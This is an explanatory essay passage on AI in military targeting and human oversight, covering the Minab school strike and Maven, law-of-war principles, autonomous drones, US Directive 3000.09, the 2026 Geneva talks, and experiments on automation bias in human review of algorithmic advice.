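Maven's image recognition used to be fairly poor. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), it correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in bad conditions, while human analysts identified 84%. The software has probably improved since then. However, better image recognition would not have helped prevent the war's worst known mistake, because the missiles hit the intended building, but the record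 of its use was wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, in the first hours of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Pupils and teachers were inside. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy compound, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016. Satellite pictures showed playing fields, and the school had its own website.

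President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. But a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the area, and only the United States was known to have that missile in this war. On 11 March the *New York Times* reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officials told the newspaper that the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school had been on the American target list, probably because of an intelligence error, so the missiles had not gone astray.

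By July, people familiar with the investigation had described missed chances to correct the record. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but planners missed the analyst's note because it was in a tool that didn't connect to theirs, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officers had ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

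In September Bloomberg published an account from people involved in the military's internal review that gave the software a larger role. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced their role. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

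Bloomberg's account is consistent with the earlier reports of human error. People had let the record go out of date, and Maven turned it into a recommendation. Other people took the recommendation as a sign that somebody had checked, though nobody had looked at the building again. Experiments have found the same automation bias in many kinds of work.

The number of dead is still in dispute:

| Source | Deaths |
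|---|---|
| American public radio, March | At least 165 civilians |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including 120 pupils |
| United Nations fact-finding mission, September | 157, including 123 children |

The first figure comes from Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and the Iranian figure comes from a CNN report carried by KEYT, an American television station. The prosecutor's and the mission's counts are the latest and are nearly the same, so they are probably the most accurate.

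An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. CNN reported that investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. On 9 November, the Pentagon said its investigation was still continuing. It had not published the findings or formally accepted responsibility.

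### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles in the law of war govern attacks like these. Their fullest statement is in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, but both accept the core of all three principles as binding custom.

*Distinction* means that an army may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Under the treaty, an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. A member of Hamas's armed wing is a lawful target even when asleep at home, so Israel did not break this rule merely by using software to find such men. Police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives normally aren't lawful targets.

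An officer who bombs men from a list he knows to be wrong one time in ten hasn't resolved the doubt about any particular man. The law doesn't say how sure an attacker must be, and the Israeli military could answer that human analysts also get names wrong. But its own rules, as it describes them, require an individual check because of that doubt. If the six officers are right, the 20-second look did not meet those rules.

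*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, but the law sets no ratio. Killing a brigade commander may change a battle, while killing a new recruit rarely does, so a standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for any junior militant isn't the case-by-case judgment the rule requires. An upper limit could comply with the rule if commanders still weighed each attack below it, as the Israeli military says they do. But even an honest commander will misjudge an attack if the software has counted five people in a house of ten.

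*Precautions* means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and times that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Minab is mainly a failure to take precautions. Just Security, a law journal, notes that the naval buildings on the same block were a lawful target. The school was not, and the planners could have learned this from a current satellite image.

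What is "feasible" depends on the pressure of battle, and an army under fire can't study every building. But the United States chose the day this war began. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who cited the school when he tried to impeach the defence secretary, said that "there's no fog of war on the first day". Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour day, a modest effort for the American military.

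An unlawful attack is a war crime only if the people responsible had a guilty state of mind. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, said that an honest mistake at Minab would not necessarily be a war crime, but that a "reckless lack of care" might make it one. The United Nations mission concluded in September that two missiles had hit the school and had been aimed at it. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian, acted recklessly and committed a war crime. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. If the warnings reported by CNN did appear on the planners' screens, they would be strong evidence of recklessness, because it is harder for officers to say afterwards that they couldn't have known when their software flags old intelligence.

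### Whether such software can spare civilians

People made terrible targeting mistakes long before they had these systems. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A fair test therefore compares the software with tired analysts and old maps, and the software could plausibly do better. It can search every new satellite picture, check a target against a list of protected sites and suggest a smaller bomb.

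Semafor applies this argument to Minab. Image software can compare old and new satellite pictures in fine detail, and the school's new walls and separate entrance were visible from above. Without that comparison, reviewers with an outdated file had little reason to doubt that the place was military. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

A comparison might well have saved the school, but only if somebody had acted on the result. An analyst had already seen the change, and the platform had reportedly flagged its intelligence as old. The military had too few people with the time and authority to stop when a warning appeared, and the same people would have had to review any alert from another program. Better software could still have helped with the analyst's note, since Maven is meant to bring scattered records together.

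The little evidence that exists from actual strikes doesn't suggest that the software protects civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examined Somalia, where American forces used Maven early on. Civilian harm rose after the software arrived, and Shabibi found no sign that it had made targeting more accurate. The rise doesn't prove that Maven caused it, because the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out many more of them. But people who say that the software protects civilians have not produced a comparison that shows it.

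Software that makes targeting more accurate can also lead an army to bomb more wrong places, because it lets the army pick more targets. Suppose that an army without the software picks 1,000 targets and gets 3% of them wrong, which is 30 places. With the software it gets only 1% wrong but picks 5,000, which is 50 places. To spare civilians, the army would have to use some of the time it saves to recheck its targets. Before Minab, the Pentagon instead cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians, while the time needed to make target lists fell from hours to minutes.

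## Weapons that attack without a further human decision

After someone switches on an autonomous weapon and sends it out, its sensors and software select what to attack, so nobody decides that a particular person should die. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender had at least made that decision. Navies have used autonomous weapons against incoming missiles since about 1980, and hardly anyone objects. Critics worry about weapons that seek out people, or vehicles with people inside.

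### From mines to searching drones

Most discussions start from the categories in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it.

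How far a weapon travels by itself doesn't matter. A cruise missile may steer itself for a thousand miles, but planners chose the building it hits. Real weapons divide the work between people and machines in many ways:

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the weapon does without further orders |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Explodes when someone or something sets it off, even years later |
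| Phalanx, a ship's gun | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | Finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles |
| Switchblade 600, an American attack drone | The target | Follows the target on the final dive if the radio link fails |
| Altius 600, an American drone that can hunt in groups | Whether to attack each target it finds | Searches for targets, recognises and tracks them |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s | Where to send it | Finds an enemy radar by its signal and dives into it |
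| V2U, a Russian drone in use since 2025 | Where to send it | Reportedly finds and chooses a target with its camera, then attacks |

The directive excludes landmines, which fit the definition awkwardly because a mine "selects" whoever steps on it. But they show the danger of a weapon that stays active after the reason for using it has gone, since old mines go on killing farmers for decades. The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator before continuing.

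Supervision only helps if the supervisor has time to think and some reason to doubt the machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries had crews, but a Pentagon advisory panel found that the system ran largely automatically and that the crews' training taught them to trust its software.

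The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, 20 minutes after scouts spotted it. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that anyone selected those targets. The directive doesn't specify how tightly an operator must define the group.

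A drone can also move from one category to another without any change to its hardware. Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, has marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. An army that was losing could quickly drop that requirement.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting the software that selects targets as part of the weapon. This would close a loophole in the present definition, which lets an army call a drone semi-autonomous because an operator "selected" the target, even if the operator only accepted whatever the software put on the screen.

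### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a United Nations panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya reported on the fighting there. In 2020 the Tripoli government, with Turkish help, had driven back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge into its target. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

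Two months later, news stories around the world announced that a robot had probably killed people on its own for the first time. But the panel hadn't stated that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or described any particular strike in which one chose its own target. Its sentence about the data link describes what the weapon could do and doesn't establish how the Libyan forces used it. The panel's job was to find breaches of the embargo, so it only needed to show that the drones were in Libya.

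The Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, disputes that the weapon was autonomous and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. STM has an interest in saying so, and it had advertised the drone's image recognition and machine learning. The report is therefore good evidence that Kargu-2 drones took part in the fighting, but only weak evidence that one of them selected a human target.

### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

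Radio jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to make their drones more autonomous. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio, and this link is weakest just before impact, when the drone flies low and is closest to the enemy's jammers.

Terminal guidance lets a drone continue to its target if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small computer on the drone compares each new video frame with the last to keep the vehicle in the centre. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that such aids raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. An army that used five to ten drones for each hit would then need fewer than two. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person still chooses the target.

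A drone that searches also needs to find its way without satellite navigation, usually by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and to recognize targets. For this it uses an object detector, a neural network that gives things in the camera's view a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score. The software then applies a rule, for example to attack the highest-ranking type of target whose score is above a threshold.

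Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, a drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, was close to the border between the two kinds. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could keep flying if they lost the signal and could use their cameras to identify and rank targets.

Some drones have reportedly attacked without a further human decision. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had found and attacked Russian vehicles without human help, on a small scale. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U can use AI to search for and select targets, even where jamming has cut all radio contact. The Ukrainians have examined captured V2Us, so they are well placed to describe the onboard computer, but they are much less likely to know what orders a particular drone had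 when it took off. They also have an interest in making Russian weapons sound sinister.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by November 2026 even activists who want a ban were saying that such drones had been used only in select instances. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it hasn't. One American project, Whiplash, is developing armed jet skis that could eventually qualify as fully autonomous weapons.

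Drones that finish an attack on a target chosen by a person are in regular use, and both sides in Ukraine have probably sent out some that select their own targets. No public evidence shows how many people the second kind has killed.

That is unlikely to change soon, because an autonomous strike looks like any other. Wreckage may include a powerful computer, but the same computer can be used for navigation, terminal guidance or selecting targets, depending on what may be only a software setting. A drone that flies on through heavy jamming might be following a target its pilot had already marked, or it might be controlled through a fibre-optic cable, as many in Ukraine now are. The best proof would be the drone's log and its orders, which the army that sent it has little reason to publish. Manufacturers' claims are less reliable, because a firm may exaggerate its product's autonomy to win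 a contract and play it down after a scandal.

### Telling fighters from civilians

The oldest objection to these weapons is that software can't make the distinctions the law of war requires. A detector may learn to recognize a tank, but nobody can see from the air whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep. A fighter also stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A soldier may recognize a white shirt waved from a window as surrender, even if he has never seen it done before.

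Even a good detector picks out more false targets where there are more civilian vehicles (the base-rate problem), so a weapon that is tolerable in open country may be indiscriminate near a town a few miles away. Suppose a drone recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian ones for military. In open country with 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 18 real targets and, on average, 0.4 false ones, so about 2% of its attacks would hit civilians. Near a town with 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles, it would pick out the same 18 real targets but 8 false ones, so about 31% of its attacks would hit civilians.

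Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, answered that robots should be compared with real soldiers, who are often frightened, exhausted or vengeful. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot, he argues, can wait until someone shoots because it doesn't have to protect itself, and it won't attack to avenge dead friends. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) sets out his design for an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and the army's orders. It allows the attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one rule requires force.

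Arkin claimed only that machines might one day do better than people, and he supported a moratorium until they did. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2009, so it would be rash to base the whole case against these weapons on its failures. The governor is harder to defend, because it can apply the rule "don't attack civilians" only if something else has already identified the civilians, which is the hardest part of the problem.

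Arkin's comparison also suits some weapons better than others. Fear is a fair argument against an infantryman kicking down a door, but the human alternative to a searching drone is usually a pilot in a cellar several miles away, who has no need to shoot first. If jamming rules the pilot out, the alternative may be artillery, which can't recognise anything. In that case, the drone might well hit fewer wrong targets, and this could be tested.

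### Dignity

Other critics object to these weapons even if they are accurate. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that it is wrong to kill someone unless a human being has considered the case and decided that killing is justified. He compares this requirement to a trial. We wouldn't let a machine sentence a defendant to death, even if it were right more often than juries, because the defendant is owed a hearing by people who understand what a death sentence is. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called for moratoria on the weapons. He later wrote that using them treats people as objects, because a target can't appeal to a machine's humanity.

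An obvious reply is that killing people with artillery shows them no more respect than killing them with an autonomous weapon. Soldiers under bombardment can't plead with anyone, and the gunners 15 miles away may never see them. Most people killed in modern wars die like this, yet few philosophers say that artillery violates human dignity.

Asaro and Heyns can answer that a gunner or his commander at least decided to attack those soldiers. This is true of some bombardments, but a commander who orders the shelling of a wood makes no decision about any particular man in it. People can also approve an attack without much thought, and it is hard to believe that the hurried checks of the names Lavender produced respected anyone's dignity.

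The dignity argument is stronger against a weapon that sorts people than against a shell, which lands where somebody aimed it. A drone that attacks anyone who fits a profile, such as men of fighting age holding a long object, kills a man for belonging to a type and gives him no way to show that he is an exception. Killing by profile is worse in policing, because a police officer may normally shoot only to stop a threat to someone's life and must look at what the person is doing now. Even so, a human sniper with orders to shoot every man in a street wrongs them in the same way, so the fault lies in killing by profile, which autonomous weapons make easy to do on a large scale.

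### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave a different argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). Their example is a soldier who joined the army because he longs to kill people of a certain race, but who obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most of us would still think it wrong to send him if we could send a decent soldier who would do the same things. They conclude that it matters morally why someone kills, as well as whom they kill. A machine has no reasons, so when it selects whom to kill, the killing can't be done for the right ones.

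One reply that seems plausible is that the commander acts, rather than the machine. A commander who launches a drone to stop an armoured attack has a reason to strike, and the drone carries out that decision as a guided missile would. This reply works when the commander knows roughly what the drone will find. It works badly if the drone searches a wide area for hours, because the commander's reason for launching it may not apply to a lorry it eventually hits.

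The other reply concerns the people at risk. Suppose that human pilots kill ten civilians in every hundred strikes and the machine kills six. An army that chose the pilots so that it could kill for better reasons would be letting four more people die for the sake of its own motives. Those four would have a much stronger complaint than anyone killed by the machine, who would have died just the same if a pilot had chosen him. Purves and his colleagues allow that large enough gains for civilians could outweigh their objection, so it is best understood as a reason to prefer a human when the results are about equal. At present nobody outside the armies has the figures to show whether the results are about equal.

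### Cheap force and the people who might refuse

A government that goes to war has to risk its own soldiers' lives and explain their deaths to their families. Reluctance to do this has prevented some wars, including foolish ones. Heyns warned in his 2013 report that machines that spare a country's soldiers could make it more willing to go to war.

Low-cost weapons are an official aim in the United States. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

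Much of this argument applies equally to drones with human pilots, missiles and any other invention that protects soldiers. Inexpensive weapons also help the weaker side. Ukraine has fewer men than Russia, and without inexpensive drones it might have lost far more territory. An army whose own people are safe can wait and look again before it attacks, though the first months of the war in Iran suggest that it may attack more instead.

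Autonomy lets a ruler carry out a drone attack with fewer people than remote control requires. If each drone needs a pilot, a ruler who wants to send 1,000 drones against a crowd must find 1,000 people willing to fly them. Anduril describes its product as teams of drones under a single operator. If one operator can manage 100 drones, the ruler needs only ten people and can choose them for loyalty.

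Such refusals have sometimes worked. In August 1991, during a coup in Moscow, officers of the elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army replaced him and the massacre went ahead. Human soldiers have carried out most of the atrocities on record, so their consciences are not a reliable safeguard. Still, a ruler who must keep thousands of armed men on his side faces a restraint that a ruler with ten operators does not, and more accurate machines would only strengthen the ruler with ten operators.

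The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that if weapons need no one to guide them, a small group could buy a very large number and kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb, choosing victims by age, sex or uniform. Nobody has done this, and anyone who tried would still need explosives, batteries and some way to get past defences. This argument and the one about refusals are the best reasons to restrict weapons that target people, because neither depends on the machine making mistakes and both hold even if Arkin turns out to be right about accuracy.

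### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

These reviews can stop a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but they are less suited to autonomous weapons. Each state judges its own weapons and rarely publishes the result. Lawyers also review a type of weapon before anyone uses it, but much depends on where an army sends it, as the example of the desert and the town shows. A software update after the review can also change what the weapon attacks.

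Directive 3000.09 adds a second check. The 2023 version asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security reports that the American mission to the United Nations had defended this wording in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right level depends on the situation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the policy did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack, though many people believe that such approval is required.

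The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the armed forces can field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

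Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these senior reviews. Nor do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided they select objects such as missiles and not people. The directive therefore sets stricter rules for machines that select people than for those that select objects, a distinction many campaigners also make.

Breaking Defense (2023) found that the 2023 revision of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 made a vague process usable, with a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. The directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised that gap and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers, which let a weapon skip the normal reviews. Lawmakers have since drafted a requirement to give notice of such waivers (U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department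 of Defense Directive 3000.09*).

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum says "undue bureaucracy" has slowed the use of AI, but it also calls for systems that are reliable and controllable and that respect the chain of command. The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and the 2023 safeguards may not remain in their present form.

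Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on the Pentagon's AI projects, some of which are weapons that recognise targets. Officials said these projects didn't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

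Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on binding rules. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants binding rules, to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Supporters argue that the existing law of war was written for human decisions and doesn't fit targeting by machine. It doesn't specify, for instance, how long a weapon may search or over how wide an area.

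The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, is that some American defence leaders think the country may be compelled to develop these weapons if its competitors do. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology. It also cited its own earlier paper, in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

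The ban on attacking civilians applies to every weapon, as Russia says. It also applied to landmines and blinding lasers, but states still found it useful to write specific rules for them, because it is much easier to prove that an army used a banned weapon than that it was careless with a permitted one. That advantage would be smaller with autonomous weapons, because inspectors can recognise a mine but may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person chose its target.

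On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and the member states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and ABC News quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the weapons, complaining that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year. The mandate at least requires the experts to draft a text, but the same states can still block a binding one in 2028.

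Supporters could negotiate a treaty without the consensus rule. When talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, Canada invited willing countries to write their own treaty. Most countries joined it, but Russia, China and the United States did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they wanted mines for defence against Russia. Members of an autonomous weapons treaty that lacked the main military powers could come under the same pressure to leave. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to have its Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by 1 October 2027, when the experts in Geneva will still be drafting.

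## Human review, and who answers for the result

Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing about whether a person must decide on every attack, but operators of other AI systems already promise human review. American police forces say that a face match is only a lead for a detective to follow, and the Israeli military says that an analyst checks each target. Welfare offices give the same assurance, and a public register of algorithms describes Avola, a program that helps decide benefit claims, as mere support for caseworkers, who have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers and their managers may treat the program's answer as objective.

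### What a reviewer needs

The promise means little unless the reviewer has time to look at the case and some information that didn't come from the machine. The Dutch civil servants who handled the highest-scoring childcare claims could read the whole application, but nobody told them why the model had picked it. A reviewer also needs the skill to judge the evidence, the authority to reject the machine's result, and a boss who won't punish them for doing so. Officials in Xinjiang could in principle let a flagged person go, but they had arrest quotas to fill.

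Few rules require all of this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, which an agency can get around by having an employee click "approve". Another 14 rely on officials' discretion to override the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" review. Together, these seven suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other evidence, but none precisely defines "meaningful" review.

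Green doubts that a better definition would help much. In experiments he cites, explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court. The court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to be arrested again, but upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. Green would require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to produce evidence that their reviewers improve its decisions.

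### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The researchers showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked whether each plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge by the shape of the wings and tail. After an AI system or a human analyst recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, participants could change theirs, and did so 23% of the time.

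When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people who knew least about the technology, 25% among those who knew a little, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake, and these estimates are better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who is misled by it.

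Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all rounds with advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those rounds include ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% or so of the time, and the public about 18%.

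Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52%. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. Even so, naming planes for a little course credit is very different from approving bombings in a war.

Experts can do far worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

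The evidence on people who check face matches is more mixed. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 volunteers a picture of a robber and three candidates that software had supposedly found. None of the candidates was the robber, and their confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 were assigned at random. Volunteers rated the man with the highest score as looking most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.2 for the man with the lowest. But when they had to name the culprit, they chose the three about equally often. In a second task, they most often picked the man whose randomly assigned file mentioned similar crimes.

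Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged matches correct three times as often as they really were.

### Overruling right advice

People also reject good advice. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 volunteers judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The volunteers were right 82.2% of the time alone and 91.3% of the time with advice from a simulated face recognition system. The system alone was right 95% of the time, and the researchers had told the volunteers this, so they would have done better by copying its every answer. Volunteers who trusted the system improved more than those who didn't.

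Time pressure can weaken human review by making people rely more on the system. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people on pairs of faces shown for two, five or ten seconds. They were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% with advice from a system that was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their answers most often in the two-second rounds. They didn't accept significantly more of the system's mistakes when rushed, but the system made only two mistakes in each set, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The faces also disappeared before the advice came, so participants couldn't look again.

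Simple arithmetic shows why it is so hard to improve on an accurate machine. Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer wrongly overturns a share *o* of its right decisions and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Human review raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more wrong decisions than they create by overturning right ones. In the test by Hua and colleagues, the system made 12 right decisions for each wrong one, so even a reviewer who caught every mistake would have lowered accuracy if they overturned more than one in 12 of the right decisions.

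However, accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, which the people affected would not. A detective who rejects a correct match loses a lead, while one who accepts a false match may send an innocent person to jail. A cautious reviewer can therefore be worth having even if overall accuracy falls.

Experience doesn't guarantee skill. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport office staff on lists of eight lookalikes chosen by face recognition software. The staff had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant wasn't listed. The 24 ordinary passport officers were right 48.1% of the time, hardly better than the 47.6% scored by untrained people, and those with more years in the job did no better. Seven specialist examiners were right 69.1% of the time. Their advantage may come from training,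 talent or both, but a police force could at least test its reviewers before relying on them.

After a disaster it can be hard to tell whether people trusted the machine too much or too little. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof blames automation bias, because the ship's combat system had marked the plane with a fighter icon. Kahn and colleagues cite the same case as an example of distrust, saying the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the plane climbing while crew members reported that it was descending, so the crew misread at least some correct information.

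### Advice from language models

A language model can give fluent reasons for its advice. That may make people more likely to defer to it, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This is worrying for police work, where "I don't know" is often the right response to a blurred photograph.

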